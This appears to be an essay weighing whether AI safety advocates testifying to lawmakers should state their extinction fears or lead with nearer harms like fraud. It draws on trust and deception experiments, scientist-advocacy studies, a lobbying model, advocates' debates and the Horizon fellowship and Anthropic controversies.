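These experiments don't show that well-meaning concealment would help an advocate, because the honest sender in them was selfish, while an advocate can be both honest and well-meaning. In a later experiment, Levine and Schweitzer varied lying and selfishness separately and found that intentions strongly affected whether people passed the money, while lying had no effect of its own. A kind liar did about as well as a kind truth-teller, so the lie gained nothing on this measure.

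Levine and Schweitzer also used a game they designed, called Rely-or-Verify, to measure whether people would depend on someone's word. Well-meant lies made people less willing to do so. The same lie therefore raised trust in the liar's goodwill and lowered trust in the liar's integrity. Levine, now a professor at Chicago Booth, says that any lie damages trust in integrity, whether it is selfish or not.

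The Rely-or-Verify game is closer to what a committee does, because members rarely need to know whether the witness would share $3 with them. They need to know whether they can take her word or should pay someone else to check it. A committee could believe she meant well and still check everything she says from then on, which would take up both sides' time and might lead the committee to stop inviting her.

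The benefit in the coin game was also clear, because participants could see the extra dollar. A senator who thinks human extinction is a fantasy won't see what he gained by not hearing about it, and he may resent that an advocate decided what he could handle.

These results also help explain the damage to trust in the earlier money game, where the partner lied to take the money. Levine and Schweitzer argue that much of the older research on deception mixed up lying with selfishness. If so, that game shows how people react when someone lies to exploit them, and an advocate caught deceiving people should expect a milder reaction as long as they believe her about why she did it.

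### From seven rounds to years in public life

In these games, Schweitzer and colleagues could hold the partner's conduct constant and change only what he said, which no one could do with real senators. We therefore know that the lies, or the losses they led to, caused the lasting distrust. But the games leave out several things that would matter to an advocate, some of which would make trust easier to rebuild and others harder.

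Some features of the experiment make recovery look easier than it is. Students saw that their partner had returned $9 even in rounds when the students had kept their money, and they couldn't walk away. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this favors recovery, since in life a betrayal may end the relationship and the injured person never sees the good behavior that follows. A committee that feels deceived can invite a different witness. Each student also dealt with a stranger alone, whereas in public life an opponent can remind everyone of a newspaper exposé whenever the witness speaks, and the story stays online.

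Good behavior was also easy to recognize in the game, because players could see whether they had received the $9. An advocate has no equally clear way to show that she is now being open. She can put her main concern in the first paragraph of her testimony, publish a list of her funders and correct errors that favor her own side. But members can't see whether she is hiding something else, and after being surprised once, they may suspect that she is.

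Other omissions probably make recovery look harder than it is. Unlike the scripted partner, the witness may have years of reliable work behind her. Tomlinson, Dineen and Lewicki (2004), in *The Road to Reconciliation*, asked what makes people willing to continue a professional relationship after a broken promise, such as a supplier delivering parts late. The past relationship and the chance of another violation mattered about as much as whether the offender apologized, how quickly and how sincerely. When the violation was more serious, people gave more weight to the past relationship and less to the chance of another violation. On this evidence, an advocate who has always had her facts right would have more to fall back on than a newcomer, however well they both apologize.

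Tomlinson and his coauthors measured willingness to reconcile, which they treat as a step before trust, so their results don't show that trust itself returned. Schweitzer and colleagues suspect that violations do more damage in established relationships than they did between the strangers in their experiment. Lount and colleagues similarly note that ten rounds of cooperation in their game can't create the feelings that come from working with someone for a year. A long record of working together may therefore make an advocate's colleagues more willing to continue with her, but also more hurt by the deception.

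Committee membership also changes. After an election or two, some senators won't remember the exposé and others will know it only as an old story. This turnover, which has no equivalent in a two-player game, might help the witness more than any apology. But staff and rival witnesses tend to stay longer than senators, and they can tell new members what happened.

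## Are scientists and public-interest advocates judged by the same rules?

Most of the people and companies in these experiments had something to be ashamed of or stood to make money. The job applicant had stolen from his employer, and the cigarette company was paying for research on smoking. The witness is hiding a belief, and few people think it is wrong to hold one, so listeners may punish her less for disclosing it than the experiments on defendants and companies suggest.

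Scientists who speak out on policy are the closest group to AI safety advocates that researchers have studied much. A climate scientist who wants coal plants closed has a cause, usually no money at stake, and a reputation for impartiality to lose. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates the concern that advocacy could damage scientists' credibility with the public from the concern that it could damage their credibility with other scientists. It also cites evidence that climate advocacy doesn't harm their credibility with the public. The experiments cover only the public, and they compare a scientist who speaks openly with one who stays neutral. They don't test how people react when someone exposes a scientist's hidden advocacy.

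### Recommending a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues showed American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the 1,235 participants were recruited to be nationally representative. The researchers wrote six versions of the post. In the mildest, Wilson only described recent evidence. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without saying what kind, called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants, or called for more nuclear power plants.

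Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for nuclear plants, and according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, it fell only slightly. Calling for limits on coal plant emissions, which is about as specific, did not lower it, so people seem to have reacted to nuclear power rather than to a scientist recommending a policy. One of the researchers adds, in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether he advocated or not, so staying neutral would have done little to improve his credibility with them.

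The same team then tested whether the specific policy mattered. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, had 2,453 American adults read part of a newspaper article by Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Wilson described the dangers in every version, and in some he also proposed either a mild law or a controversial one. On flu, for example, the mild law required signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one required every American to get a flu shot each year.

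Only the proposal for compulsory flu shots reduced his credibility, by 0.38 points on an 8-point scale, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The mild proposals on climate change and severe weather raised it, and so did the controversial one on severe weather, which restricted building on the coast. Beall, Myers and colleagues found errors in their data and republished the figures in *Correction* (2019), but the pattern stayed the same. They suggest that only the flu shot proposal hurt his credibility because it would apply to every reader's own body, whereas few readers own land by the sea.

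They also asked people why they thought Wilson had written the article. People who thought he wanted to persuade the public didn't find him less credible on any of the four topics, and found him more credible on two. People who thought he wanted to promote himself found him less credible on all four. This is encouraging for the witness, whose fear of extinction is hard to attribute to personal gain. However, the researchers didn't control what people believed about Wilson's motives, so readers who already liked him may have assumed that he meant well.

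Dutch readers reacted in much the same way to a smaller cause. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 people an article by an invented professor on why gardens with plants are better for the climate than tiled ones. In one version he gave only the facts, and in the other he also told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. His credibility averaged 5.3 on a 7-point scale when he advocated and 5.1 when he gave only the facts (d of about 0.2). The gain was mostly in how sensitive he seemed and how much he seemed to care about society, which is close to benevolence. The researchers had picked gardens partly because hardly anyone objects to them, so the result is weak evidence about causes that listeners find alarming.

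What people expect of a speaker also matters. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who led some people to believe that climate scientists mostly want to inform and others to believe that they mostly want to persuade. A purely informative message raised trust in the first group and lowered it in the second, and a persuasive message did the reverse. Forehand and Grier found something similar with companies, which suffered when their stated motive didn't match the one people saw. A committee expects a witness from an advocacy group to advocate, so a neutral lecture might make senators more suspicious of her.

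Van Sebille and colleagues cite a 68-country survey by Cologna and colleagues (2025), in which a majority in almost every country wanted scientists involved in policymaking. An earlier study by Cologna and colleagues found that 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific policies. In that study, advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest. These answers concern scientists, whom people generally trust, and a question about "specific policies" lets everyone imagine a policy they like, whereas naming nuclear power or compulsory flu shots makes some people consider one they dislike.

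### Stating a value

Scientists can also disclose their values, which is closer to disclosing a motive. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested this with bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics whose safety scientists dispute. In the first experiment, 494 Americans saw the last slide of a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, who concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. On some slides he also said that he prioritized economic growth or public health. In the second experiment, with 482 people, he recommended stricter or looser regulation instead of reporting a finding.

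The researchers had first asked participants which of the two priorities they favored. The table shows how much stating a value changed trust in Spence on a 7-point scale, compared with stating none. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Participant favors | Spence favors | Finding fits his value | Finding goes against it | Recommendation fits his value | Recommendation goes against it |
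|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Public health | -0.92* | -0.19 | -0.06 | -0.41 |
| Economic growth | Economic growth | -1.01* | 0.10 | -0.74 | 0.11 |
| Public health | Economic growth | -1.64* | -0.67* | -1.96* | -0.92* |
| Economic growth | Public health | -0.42 | -0.47 | -0.57 | -0.48 |

Stating a value never raised trust significantly, even among people who shared it, which counts against the idea that audiences reward scientists for being open. When Spence reported a finding that matched his stated value, trust in him fell by about a point even among people who shared that value, presumably because they suspected he had found what he wanted to find. When he made a recommendation, stating his value didn't clearly reduce their trust, perhaps because they expect values to play a part in policy.

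The blank-looking cells deserve some caution, because each figure comes from a subgroup of 67 to 171 people, split across three versions of the slide. A real loss of half a point could fail to reach significance. Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory. The trust scale may also exaggerate the loss. Two of its seven questions asked whether Spence would keep his conclusions independent of his political values and whether he would fully consider studies that didn't match them, and someone who has just announced his values is bound to score worse on those. But he also scored lower on a separate scale covering honesty, competence and sincerity, so the wording can't explain the whole loss.

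Wilson mostly kept people's trust because he told them what he wanted done, and most of them could see a public benefit in it. Spence lost trust because he told people which of two good things he would sacrifice for the other just before asking them to accept his reading of disputed evidence, which gave them a reason to doubt that reading. Economic growth was the more damaging value to state, as one might expect on a question about a possibly harmful chemical.

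The witness resembles Spence in some ways and Wilson in others. She is asking for a law, which puts her on the right-hand side of the table. But she will also make claims about how dangerous AI is, and these match her stated fear exactly, which puts her in the column where even sympathetic people rated Spence lower. She could reduce the problem by telling the committee about evidence against her view, such as a widely reported AI scare that turned out to be false.

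Her fear is also more a belief about facts than a value. A senator who learns of it may conclude that she is wrong about the facts, but he won't conclude that she wants something he opposes, because almost nobody favors human extinction. That kind of disagreement raises doubts about her judgment more than about her fairness, and we can't infer how people react to it from the case of Spence's stated priorities. Wilson's call for nuclear plants is the closer comparison, since he openly held a position that many people disliked, and he lost a little credibility for it.

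In both BPA experiments, Spence gained more trust by warning about BPA than he lost by stating a value. Trust was 1.33 points higher when he concluded that BPA was harmful, and 1.46 points higher when he called for stricter rules. People may place somewhat more trust in anyone who warns them of a danger, at least if they can easily imagine the danger.

### When trust rises and agreement falls

Health officials face a harder version of the choice, because an honest account of a vaccine includes reasons not to take it. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read a vague, reassuring description of a vaccine, and others read an open account of either its good or its bad features.

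People who read about the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to be vaccinated, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The interviews with German adults suggested the same pattern, but an experiment can show that openness caused both the lower willingness and the higher trust.

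This is the clearest case in the literature of the two outcomes moving in opposite directions. If Petersen and colleagues had asked only about willingness to be vaccinated, openness would have looked like a mistake.

Disclosure may work out better or worse for the witness than for the officials. She might lose less agreement, because her fear of extinction is not a reason to tolerate voice-cloning fraud, whereas a side effect is a direct reason to refuse a vaccine. But people can easily believe an official who admits a side effect, and they may find the witness's fear harder to believe. Trust in her honesty could rise while trust in her judgment fell, as happened to an expert blogger in an experiment by Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme. When the blogger admitted the flaws in a study, readers rated him higher on integrity and benevolence and lower on expertise.

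Trust can also rise without making people more inclined to act. Readers found the Dutch professor more credible when he told them to remove their tiles, but they were no more likely to feel called to action than those who had read only the facts.

### Does the public mind who is speaking?

An advocacy group that campaigns under its own name reveals its interest to everyone who recognizes the name. In *Can interest groups shape public opinion?* (2026), Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues tested how this disclosure affects the message. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 people in Germany and the United Kingdom about two climate policies: a subsidy for buying electric cars and a tax on carbon dioxide.

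Some participants read only a neutral introduction to the policy. Others saw arguments for it in a text, a flyer or a video. These arguments came from Greenpeace alone or from Greenpeace together with business groups, unions and charities, though some flyers and videos named no source. Some versions added that Greenpeace was organizing a protest. Participants then stated how they would vote in a referendum and could sign a letter to the minister responsible, which the researchers forwarded.

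Every message raised support for the subsidy by about the same amount. An anonymous flyer did as well as one from Greenpeace or the broad coalition. The messages did little for the carbon tax, which would cost people money. Only the video raised support in the imagined referendum, and only the endorsement by Greenpeace alone led more people to sign the letter.

On these results, a campaign group loses nothing by signing its name, at least when it argues for something popular. It may not gain much by borrowing a more respectable name either, so a disguise like Merck's carries a risk with little to show for it. (Coalitions may still help with legislators. Hartmann and colleagues cite observational studies in which broad coalitions got more of what they wanted from lawmakers.)

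But participants probably weren't surprised that Greenpeace favored climate policy. The researchers didn't ask what people already expected, and they cite earlier work by Andreas Dür in which a group's name mattered most when the group took an unexpected position. An AI safety institute discussing phone scams is more unexpected than Greenpeace discussing electric cars. The experiment also measured opinion right after a single message, with no opponent to answer it. An opponent is the person most likely to tell the committee who the witness is.

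### Why opponents attack advocates

In real politics, somebody usually has to look for the old blog post and pay to publicize it, although we have so far treated exposure as an accident for convenience. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020), in *Merchants of doubt*, built a mathematical model of when deliberate exposure is worthwhile.

In the model, a legislator doesn't know whether some danger is serious. A campaign group does know, and can spend money on lobbying her. A "moderate" group lobbies only when the danger is serious, while a "radical" one lobbies either way. She can't tell which kind she is dealing with. Passing a law takes time and effort, so she will act only if she is confident enough that the danger is serious. Everyone knows that a company that would have to obey the law wants her to do nothing, so she ignores what it says about the danger.

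When the group lobbies, she updates her belief with Bayes' rule. If q is the chance she first gave to the danger being serious, and r is the chance that the group is radical, the new chance is

q / (q + (1 − q) × r).

Suppose that q is 25 percent, r is 10 percent, and she will act only if the chance is above 50 percent. Hearing from the group raises the chance to 77 percent, so she acts. If r were one in three, the chance would reach only 50 percent and she would do nothing. The company can therefore block the law by making her doubt the group more, without mentioning the danger.

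It does this by paying for an investigation of the group. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon give an example in which the investigation accuses every radical group and half of the moderate ones of being radical. The legislator knows it is rigged, but an accusation is still more likely if the group really is radical, so when she sees one she raises r from 10 percent to 18 percent.

With the numbers above, that isn't enough, because hearing from the group would still take her to 65 percent. The investigation accuses so many honest groups that an accusation means little. The company does better with a more selective investigation. Out of 100 groups, 10 are radical and 90 are moderate. If the investigation accuses all 10 radicals and only 20 of the moderates, one accused group in three is radical, and she won't act on what an accused group tells her. The chance that she passes a law falls from 32.5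 percent to 17.5 percent. The risk for the company is that she now fully believes any group the investigation clears, and passes the strictest law when that group lobbies.

In this model, the investigation misleads the legislator about some honest groups, but she is still better off on average because she wastes less effort on unnecessary laws. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon caution that society may not be better off.

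The attack benefits the company only if the policymaker would otherwise have believed the group and acted. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon conclude that creating doubt is more profitable when people widely trust the group. An advocate's chance of exposure should therefore rise as she becomes more influential, and it may be highest in the month when her bill is about to pass. In Lount and colleagues' game, ten rounds of cooperation protected players from the effects of a later defection, but in politics a long record of reliability also gives opponents a reason to investigate an advocate.

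Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon don't test this theory with data. It assumes that the company commits to publishing its investigation even if the result favors the group, which they admit is a strong assumption. They show that in many cases the company could get the same effect by funding a think tank whose staff ranges from respected scholars to partisans, so that legislators are never sure when to believe it. In the model, the group also has no way to answer the accusation.

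The attacks that inspired Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's model were mostly false. In 1996, a newspaper article accused the climate scientist Ben Santer of altering an international report to deceive policymakers, when he had only edited his chapter in response to comments from other scientists. The model leaves out the possibility that the company finds hard evidence that a group is radical, because that wouldn't explain attacks like this one on moderate scientists. If the company had such evidence, the legislator would just ignore the group.

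The witness may be in that simpler position. She would want her bill even if voice-cloning fraud were rare, because it would also make dangerous AI less likely. That makes her a radical on fraud in the model's sense, even if her figures are accurate, and a leaked email about extinction would prove it. A senator who read the email could reasonably conclude that her decision to testify is no evidence of how common fraud is.

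Disclosing her motive doesn't change that, since a senator who hears about extinction in her first sentence should draw the same conclusion. But he would draw it before relying on her, and her opponents would gain nothing by leaking an email about her motive. He could then examine the fraud figures directly. The model leaves out evidence that a legislator can check for himself, which is the kind a witness with a known motive most needs.

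## How closely do these experiments match the position of AI safety advocates?

AI safety advocates have argued among themselves for years about whether to lead with extinction risk. They rely mostly on anecdotes and their views about honesty, but some of their claims are in effect predictions about how listeners will react, which we can compare with the experiments.

### Advocates who want the main fear named

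Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that people who mention extinction as though it were embarrassing encourage their listeners to find it embarrassing. His main example of what happens when people leave extinction out is SB 1047, a California bill that he says would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of whom are his friends, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it.

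One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thinks it was too mild to make sense. Senator Ted Cruz was saying that regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance was saying that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares infers that politicians saw the bill as attempted regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to suit themselves, because people who feared that everyone would die would have asked for more than paperwork. Even he doesn't clearly claim that a more candid bill would have been more likely to pass. He admits that the evidence fits his friend's account as well as his own, and he recalls expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he says this could be hindsight.

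He does claim that it protects later ones. In the comments, he writes that an advocate who talks only about AI-assisted bioweapons uses up "future credibility", because officials may be exasperated when she comes back a year later to say that we are all on track to die. The committee witness might end up admitting to framing in the same way.

Soares's best evidence is the response to a book on extinction from AI that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. However, most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Officials may think no less of someone who warns them about extinction, but still worry about what voters would think of them for repeating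 the warning.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour go further in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They write about people who privately think the race to build human-level AI should stop, but who publicly support something weaker because it sounds more reasonable. Some promoted responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to have certain safeguards before they build more powerful systems. Leahy and Alfour call this concealment lying, whatever the intention, because it predictably leaves people with false beliefs. They also say it hurts colleagues who speak openly, since companies can point to the moderates as proof that the others are a fringe.

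Some commenters objected to the word "lying". One, who worked with a researcher the post had criticized, wrote that most people wouldn't use the word for this, and that accusing someone of bad faith makes discussion almost impossible. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour complained that readers had told him lies of omission are not lies. Rogers and his coauthors would agree with him that omission can deceive, though their participants did care how someone had misled them.

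Another commenter objected that many of the people under attack don't hold the belief they are accused of hiding. I think this would be the better objection if the debate were about evidence rather than vocabulary.

Some AI safety advocates think that good regulation, short of a halt, could bring the risk below 10 percent. Their silence about a halt would then reflect real disagreement rather than a hidden motive, and an outsider would have trouble telling which it was.

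### Advocates who want to start somewhere else

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defense of leading with nearer harms. They work for two nonprofits and a campaign agency, and they take extinction seriously. They argue that advocates should start with harms to jobs and children because most people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect an AI takeover to their own lives.

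They think this could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the public demands action after a teenager's suicide that a chatbot seems to have encouraged, lawmakers might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. They compare this to the environmental movement, in which people who cared about air quality, wildlife and energy security ended up behind one agenda. They admit that a campaign could instead stall at age limits for chatbots, and that they have taken their psychological theories from other subjects without testing them on AI.

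Others stress that advocates can sincerely worry about several things at once. Eli Tyre agreed with most of what Leahy and Alfour wrote, but he thought that most people who argue for regulation because of bioweapons really do consider them a risk in the next 15 years. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an analysis of posts on LessWrong, a forum where many of these arguments take place, found that writers moved toward more tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and that most wrote about the full range of risks. Some advocates who now talk about nearer harms may have changed their emphasis because the technology changed, but forum posts can't show which worry moves a person most.

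In a footnote, Soares suggests telling a senator what you believe, adding that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offering to work together where your interests overlap. This is narrower than one commenter's reading of him, that you should always pitch an issue the way it looks to you, whatever the audience thinks. The commenter called the strong version of that view "obviously false". The witness could follow Soares's suggestion in 30 seconds and spend the rest of her time on fraud. Both sides would let her talk about fraud, so they really disagree about whether she should also say what she believes.

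### Experiments on messages about AI

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim. According to the University of Zurich, people stayed alert to present threats even after seeing apocalyptic warnings. Hoes's summary, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, gives a sample of 10,800 and adds that people consistently put bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of extinction.

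These two findings have different implications for the witness. Senators who hear about extinction probably won't lose interest in fraud, so candor would hurt her case less than the critics suggest. But if senators are like the public, they will still care more about the nearer harms, which is why she wanted to lead with them. Survey respondents also don't have to set a legislative agenda, whereas a committee with time for one AI bill this year might have to choose, even if its members worry about both.

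In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Extinction came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

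The result supports leading with jobs if the aim is to get attention. It is weak evidence on whether an extinction message does harm, because the method only ranks messages against each other. The lowest-ranked message might still win more support than saying nothing. The high score for jobs may also overstate its political appeal, since people in the researchers' focus groups cared about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political issue. Fraud wasn't among the six themes.

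*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey, taken before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, that asked people how large the risk is and how high a priority reducing it should be. The survey can show whether views shifted over the event, but not whether a milder talk would have shifted them more, because everyone surveyed attended the same talk.

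None of this research measures trust in the person speaking. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which an AI safety advocate's undisclosed motive is revealed, so the only evidence we have on that comes from the front groups, the tobacco foundation and the experiments on disclosing AI use.

### Two accusations

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a little-known nonprofit. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

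Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told the reporter it was "all kind of hidden". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement suggested an attempt to mask where the fellows came from. Horizon's director replied that the program didn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows.

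The reporter had also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the program valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. The document doesn't strictly contradict the denials, but it looks bad beside them. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, denial helped people only as long as no evidence of guilt turned up, and such evidence may turn up soon for an organization with years of web pages.

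Anyone who looked could have found much of the story. Horizon's website listed its fellows and where they worked, and a federal law from 1970 allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Fortune (2023) nevertheless described the funder as "covertly wielding influence". Information on a public website can still be unknown to nearly everyone who works in the same building as the fellows.

The critics also suspected a motive other than fear of extinction. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so the critics worried that the fellows would help write rules that protected those companies from competitors. Moskovitz said that any returns from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy. This is the risk that suspicious listeners will imagine a worse motive than the real one, and these critics could point to some financial ties.

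The accusation against Anthropic two years later is importantly different because it followed an open warning. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) recounts that Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* adds that he accused many people of pretending that AI couldn't threaten humanity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder. *Reid Hoffman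 rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the accusation and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

Clark spoke openly about his fear and was still accused of regulatory capture. This counts against Soares's reading of SB 1047, which was that politicians suspected capture because the bill didn't mention extinction. One case doesn't refute him, especially since Anthropic sells AI and has an obvious commercial interest in the rules. A nonprofit witness has less to gain, but candor only protects her from the accusation that she hid her fear. An opponent can still say the fear is a cover for another motive, and if she has no other motive, she can't answer that accusation by disclosing one.

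### Where the experiments fit and where they don't

| | In most of the experiments | For AI safety advocates | Likely effect on the harm from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker holds back | Misconduct, money or the use of a tool | A belief, and sometimes a funder | Smaller for a belief |
| How | A false statement, a misleading name or silence | Emphasis on other things she also believes | Smaller |
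| Where the evidence is | Out of the audience's reach | Often in old posts and papers | Exposure is likelier, but less of a revelation |
| Who reveals it | A neutral party who is right | An opponent who may add false charges | Unclear |
| Who is listening | Mostly students with no stake | Politicians and their parties | Varies with the listener |
| Who suffers | The speaker | The speaker and her colleagues | Larger in total |

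Advocates can be open about their beliefs without disclosing their funders. When Leahy and Alfour published their post, a campaign called Control AI was driving a truck around London's Parliament Square, showing a video of prominent people describing the chance of disaster. The campaign was open about its fear of AI, but its website didn't say who ran it. Commenters asked Leahy and Alfour whether they had a connection to it, and the site later named a director who also worked at Conjecture, Leahy's company. For advocates with undisclosed backers, the tobacco survey is a better guide than the confessions of politicians.

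Emphasis is hardest to judge when somebody asks a direct question. In the comments on Leahy and Alfour's post, people argue at length about Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank. At a Senate hearing, Senator Peters asked the witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI, and Matheny said that it was a difficult question and that he didn't know. One commenter thought this would count as a lie if you defined lying strictly enough. Another watched the video and pointed out that the senator had ended by asking how fast things were moving, so Matheny might have been expressing uncertainty about timing. A third thought he had avoided the question, which was hiding but not lying. The commenters knew the subject well and had a recording, but they still couldn't agree. An experimenter can tell participants that the speaker lied, but real listeners have to decide for themselves,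 and many will decide according to what they already thought of the speaker.

An opponent can easily expose an advocate's motives by searching the written record. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children, but a footnote in the same paper says that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and their community to act. Anyone who wants to discredit a campaign that follows their advice can quote it. But a public record also lets the advocate say that she never hid anything, and if she has written about fraud for years as well as about extinction, it supports her claim to care about both. We can't tell from the stealing-thunder experiments how listeners treat someone who disclosed her motive years ago in a place they never looked. They might count it as candor, or feel that she should have told them in person.

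The people who reveal secrets in the experiments, such as Brian's oversight committee, have no grudge and get the facts right. Real accusers usually want something, which could help or hurt the witness. Senators may discount a charge that comes from a company her bill would regulate. But a hostile accuser can mix a true charge with a false one, for example by combining the witness's real concern about extinction with a false claim that she is protecting big AI companies. She would then have to admit part of the accusation while denying the rest.

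Partisan audiences hear different versions of the same exposé. The critics in Politico's story mostly worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms such as bias. When the Daily Caller News Foundation retold the story, it described the funder as "left-wing billionaire-backed". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* emphasized RAND's influence on the Biden administration. A Republican who read those versions might object more to the network's politics than to its views on extinction, and a witness who opened by talking about extinction would not answer that objection. Few of the experiments included anything like this, although conservatives in the tobacco survey were less troubled than others to learn who funded the foundation.

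Colleagues bear some of the harm whether an advocate hides her views or states them bluntly. Politico's article also covered RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which both had Open Philanthropy grants and had to explain that their funder didn't control their work. The closest experimental evidence is the front-group study, in which the sponsor's credibility fell along with the group's. Leahy and Alfour argue that silence does harm even if nobody exposes it, because each advocate who sounds moderate makes the blunt ones look more extreme. Blunt advocates can do harm as well. After an attack on an AI executive, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm about extinction before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into politics. That is hard to prove,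 and experiments that ask students to rate a speaker from 1 to 7 wouldn't detect this kind of harm.

### Have other people's warnings made candor cheaper?

Heads and staff of AI companies have continued to warn openly about the technology in 2026. If enough prominent people say that AI could kill everyone, the witness should look less strange when she says it too. Soares already advises advocates to answer skeptics by pointing to the Nobel laureates and company heads who share the concern.

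Officials in Washington seem more willing to listen than they used to be, but advocates disagree about why. A commenter on Soares's post credited the change almost entirely to AI systems getting better. Soares replied that congressional staffers had been surprisingly receptive as early as the summer of 2023, and he gave much of the credit to people who had spoken bluntly to them. Neither mentioned warnings from companies as the main cause. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) wrote in February that most policymakers still hadn't heard of extinction risk from AI. He thought policy groups worried too much about respectability when the real problem was that nobody had told policymakers about the risk.

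Listeners may also suspect a company's motives for warning about AI. A senator who agrees with Sacks will have heard that fear of AI is a business strategy, so a witness who cites Anthropic's leaders to show that her fear is reasonable may confirm his suspicion. Independent scientists who don't own shares in an AI company would be safer to cite.

The warnings probably change the effect of hiding a concern about extinction more than the effect of disclosing it. The more often senators hear AI experts talk about extinction, the more of them will assume that a witness from an AI safety group has it in mind. Forehand and Grier's companies did worst when they left out a motive that their audience already suspected. Surveys that show people the same testimony before and after a wave of public warnings would test this much better than an experiment on baby food and software companies.

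## Does the evidence favor candor over framing that may be exposed?

The witness has to choose before she knows whether anyone will expose her. If she is candid, she accepts a certain, smaller loss now to avoid a larger one that may never come. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the larger loss is and how much larger it would be.

### The break-even chance of exposure

Take as a starting point how the committee would regard her if her motives never came up, and count everything as a gain or loss from there. The calculation needs four numbers:

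- c is what candor costs her. She pays it whatever happens later.
- g is what she gains from framing if nobody finds out, for instance because senators warm to a witness who talks about things they already care about.
- L is what she loses if she frames and someone exposes her.
- p is the chance that someone does.

Candor leaves her at −c. Framing gives her g with probability 1 − p and −L with probability p, which averages out at (1 − p)g − pL. So candor does better when

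−c > (1 − p)g − pL,

which rearranges to

p > (g + c) / (g + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even exposure probability. The numerator is what she gives up by being candid, including the gain from framing. The denominator is how much worse off she is if her framing is exposed than if it isn't. If L is no larger than c, the fraction is at least 1 and candor is never the better choice, because being caught would be no worse for her than being candid.

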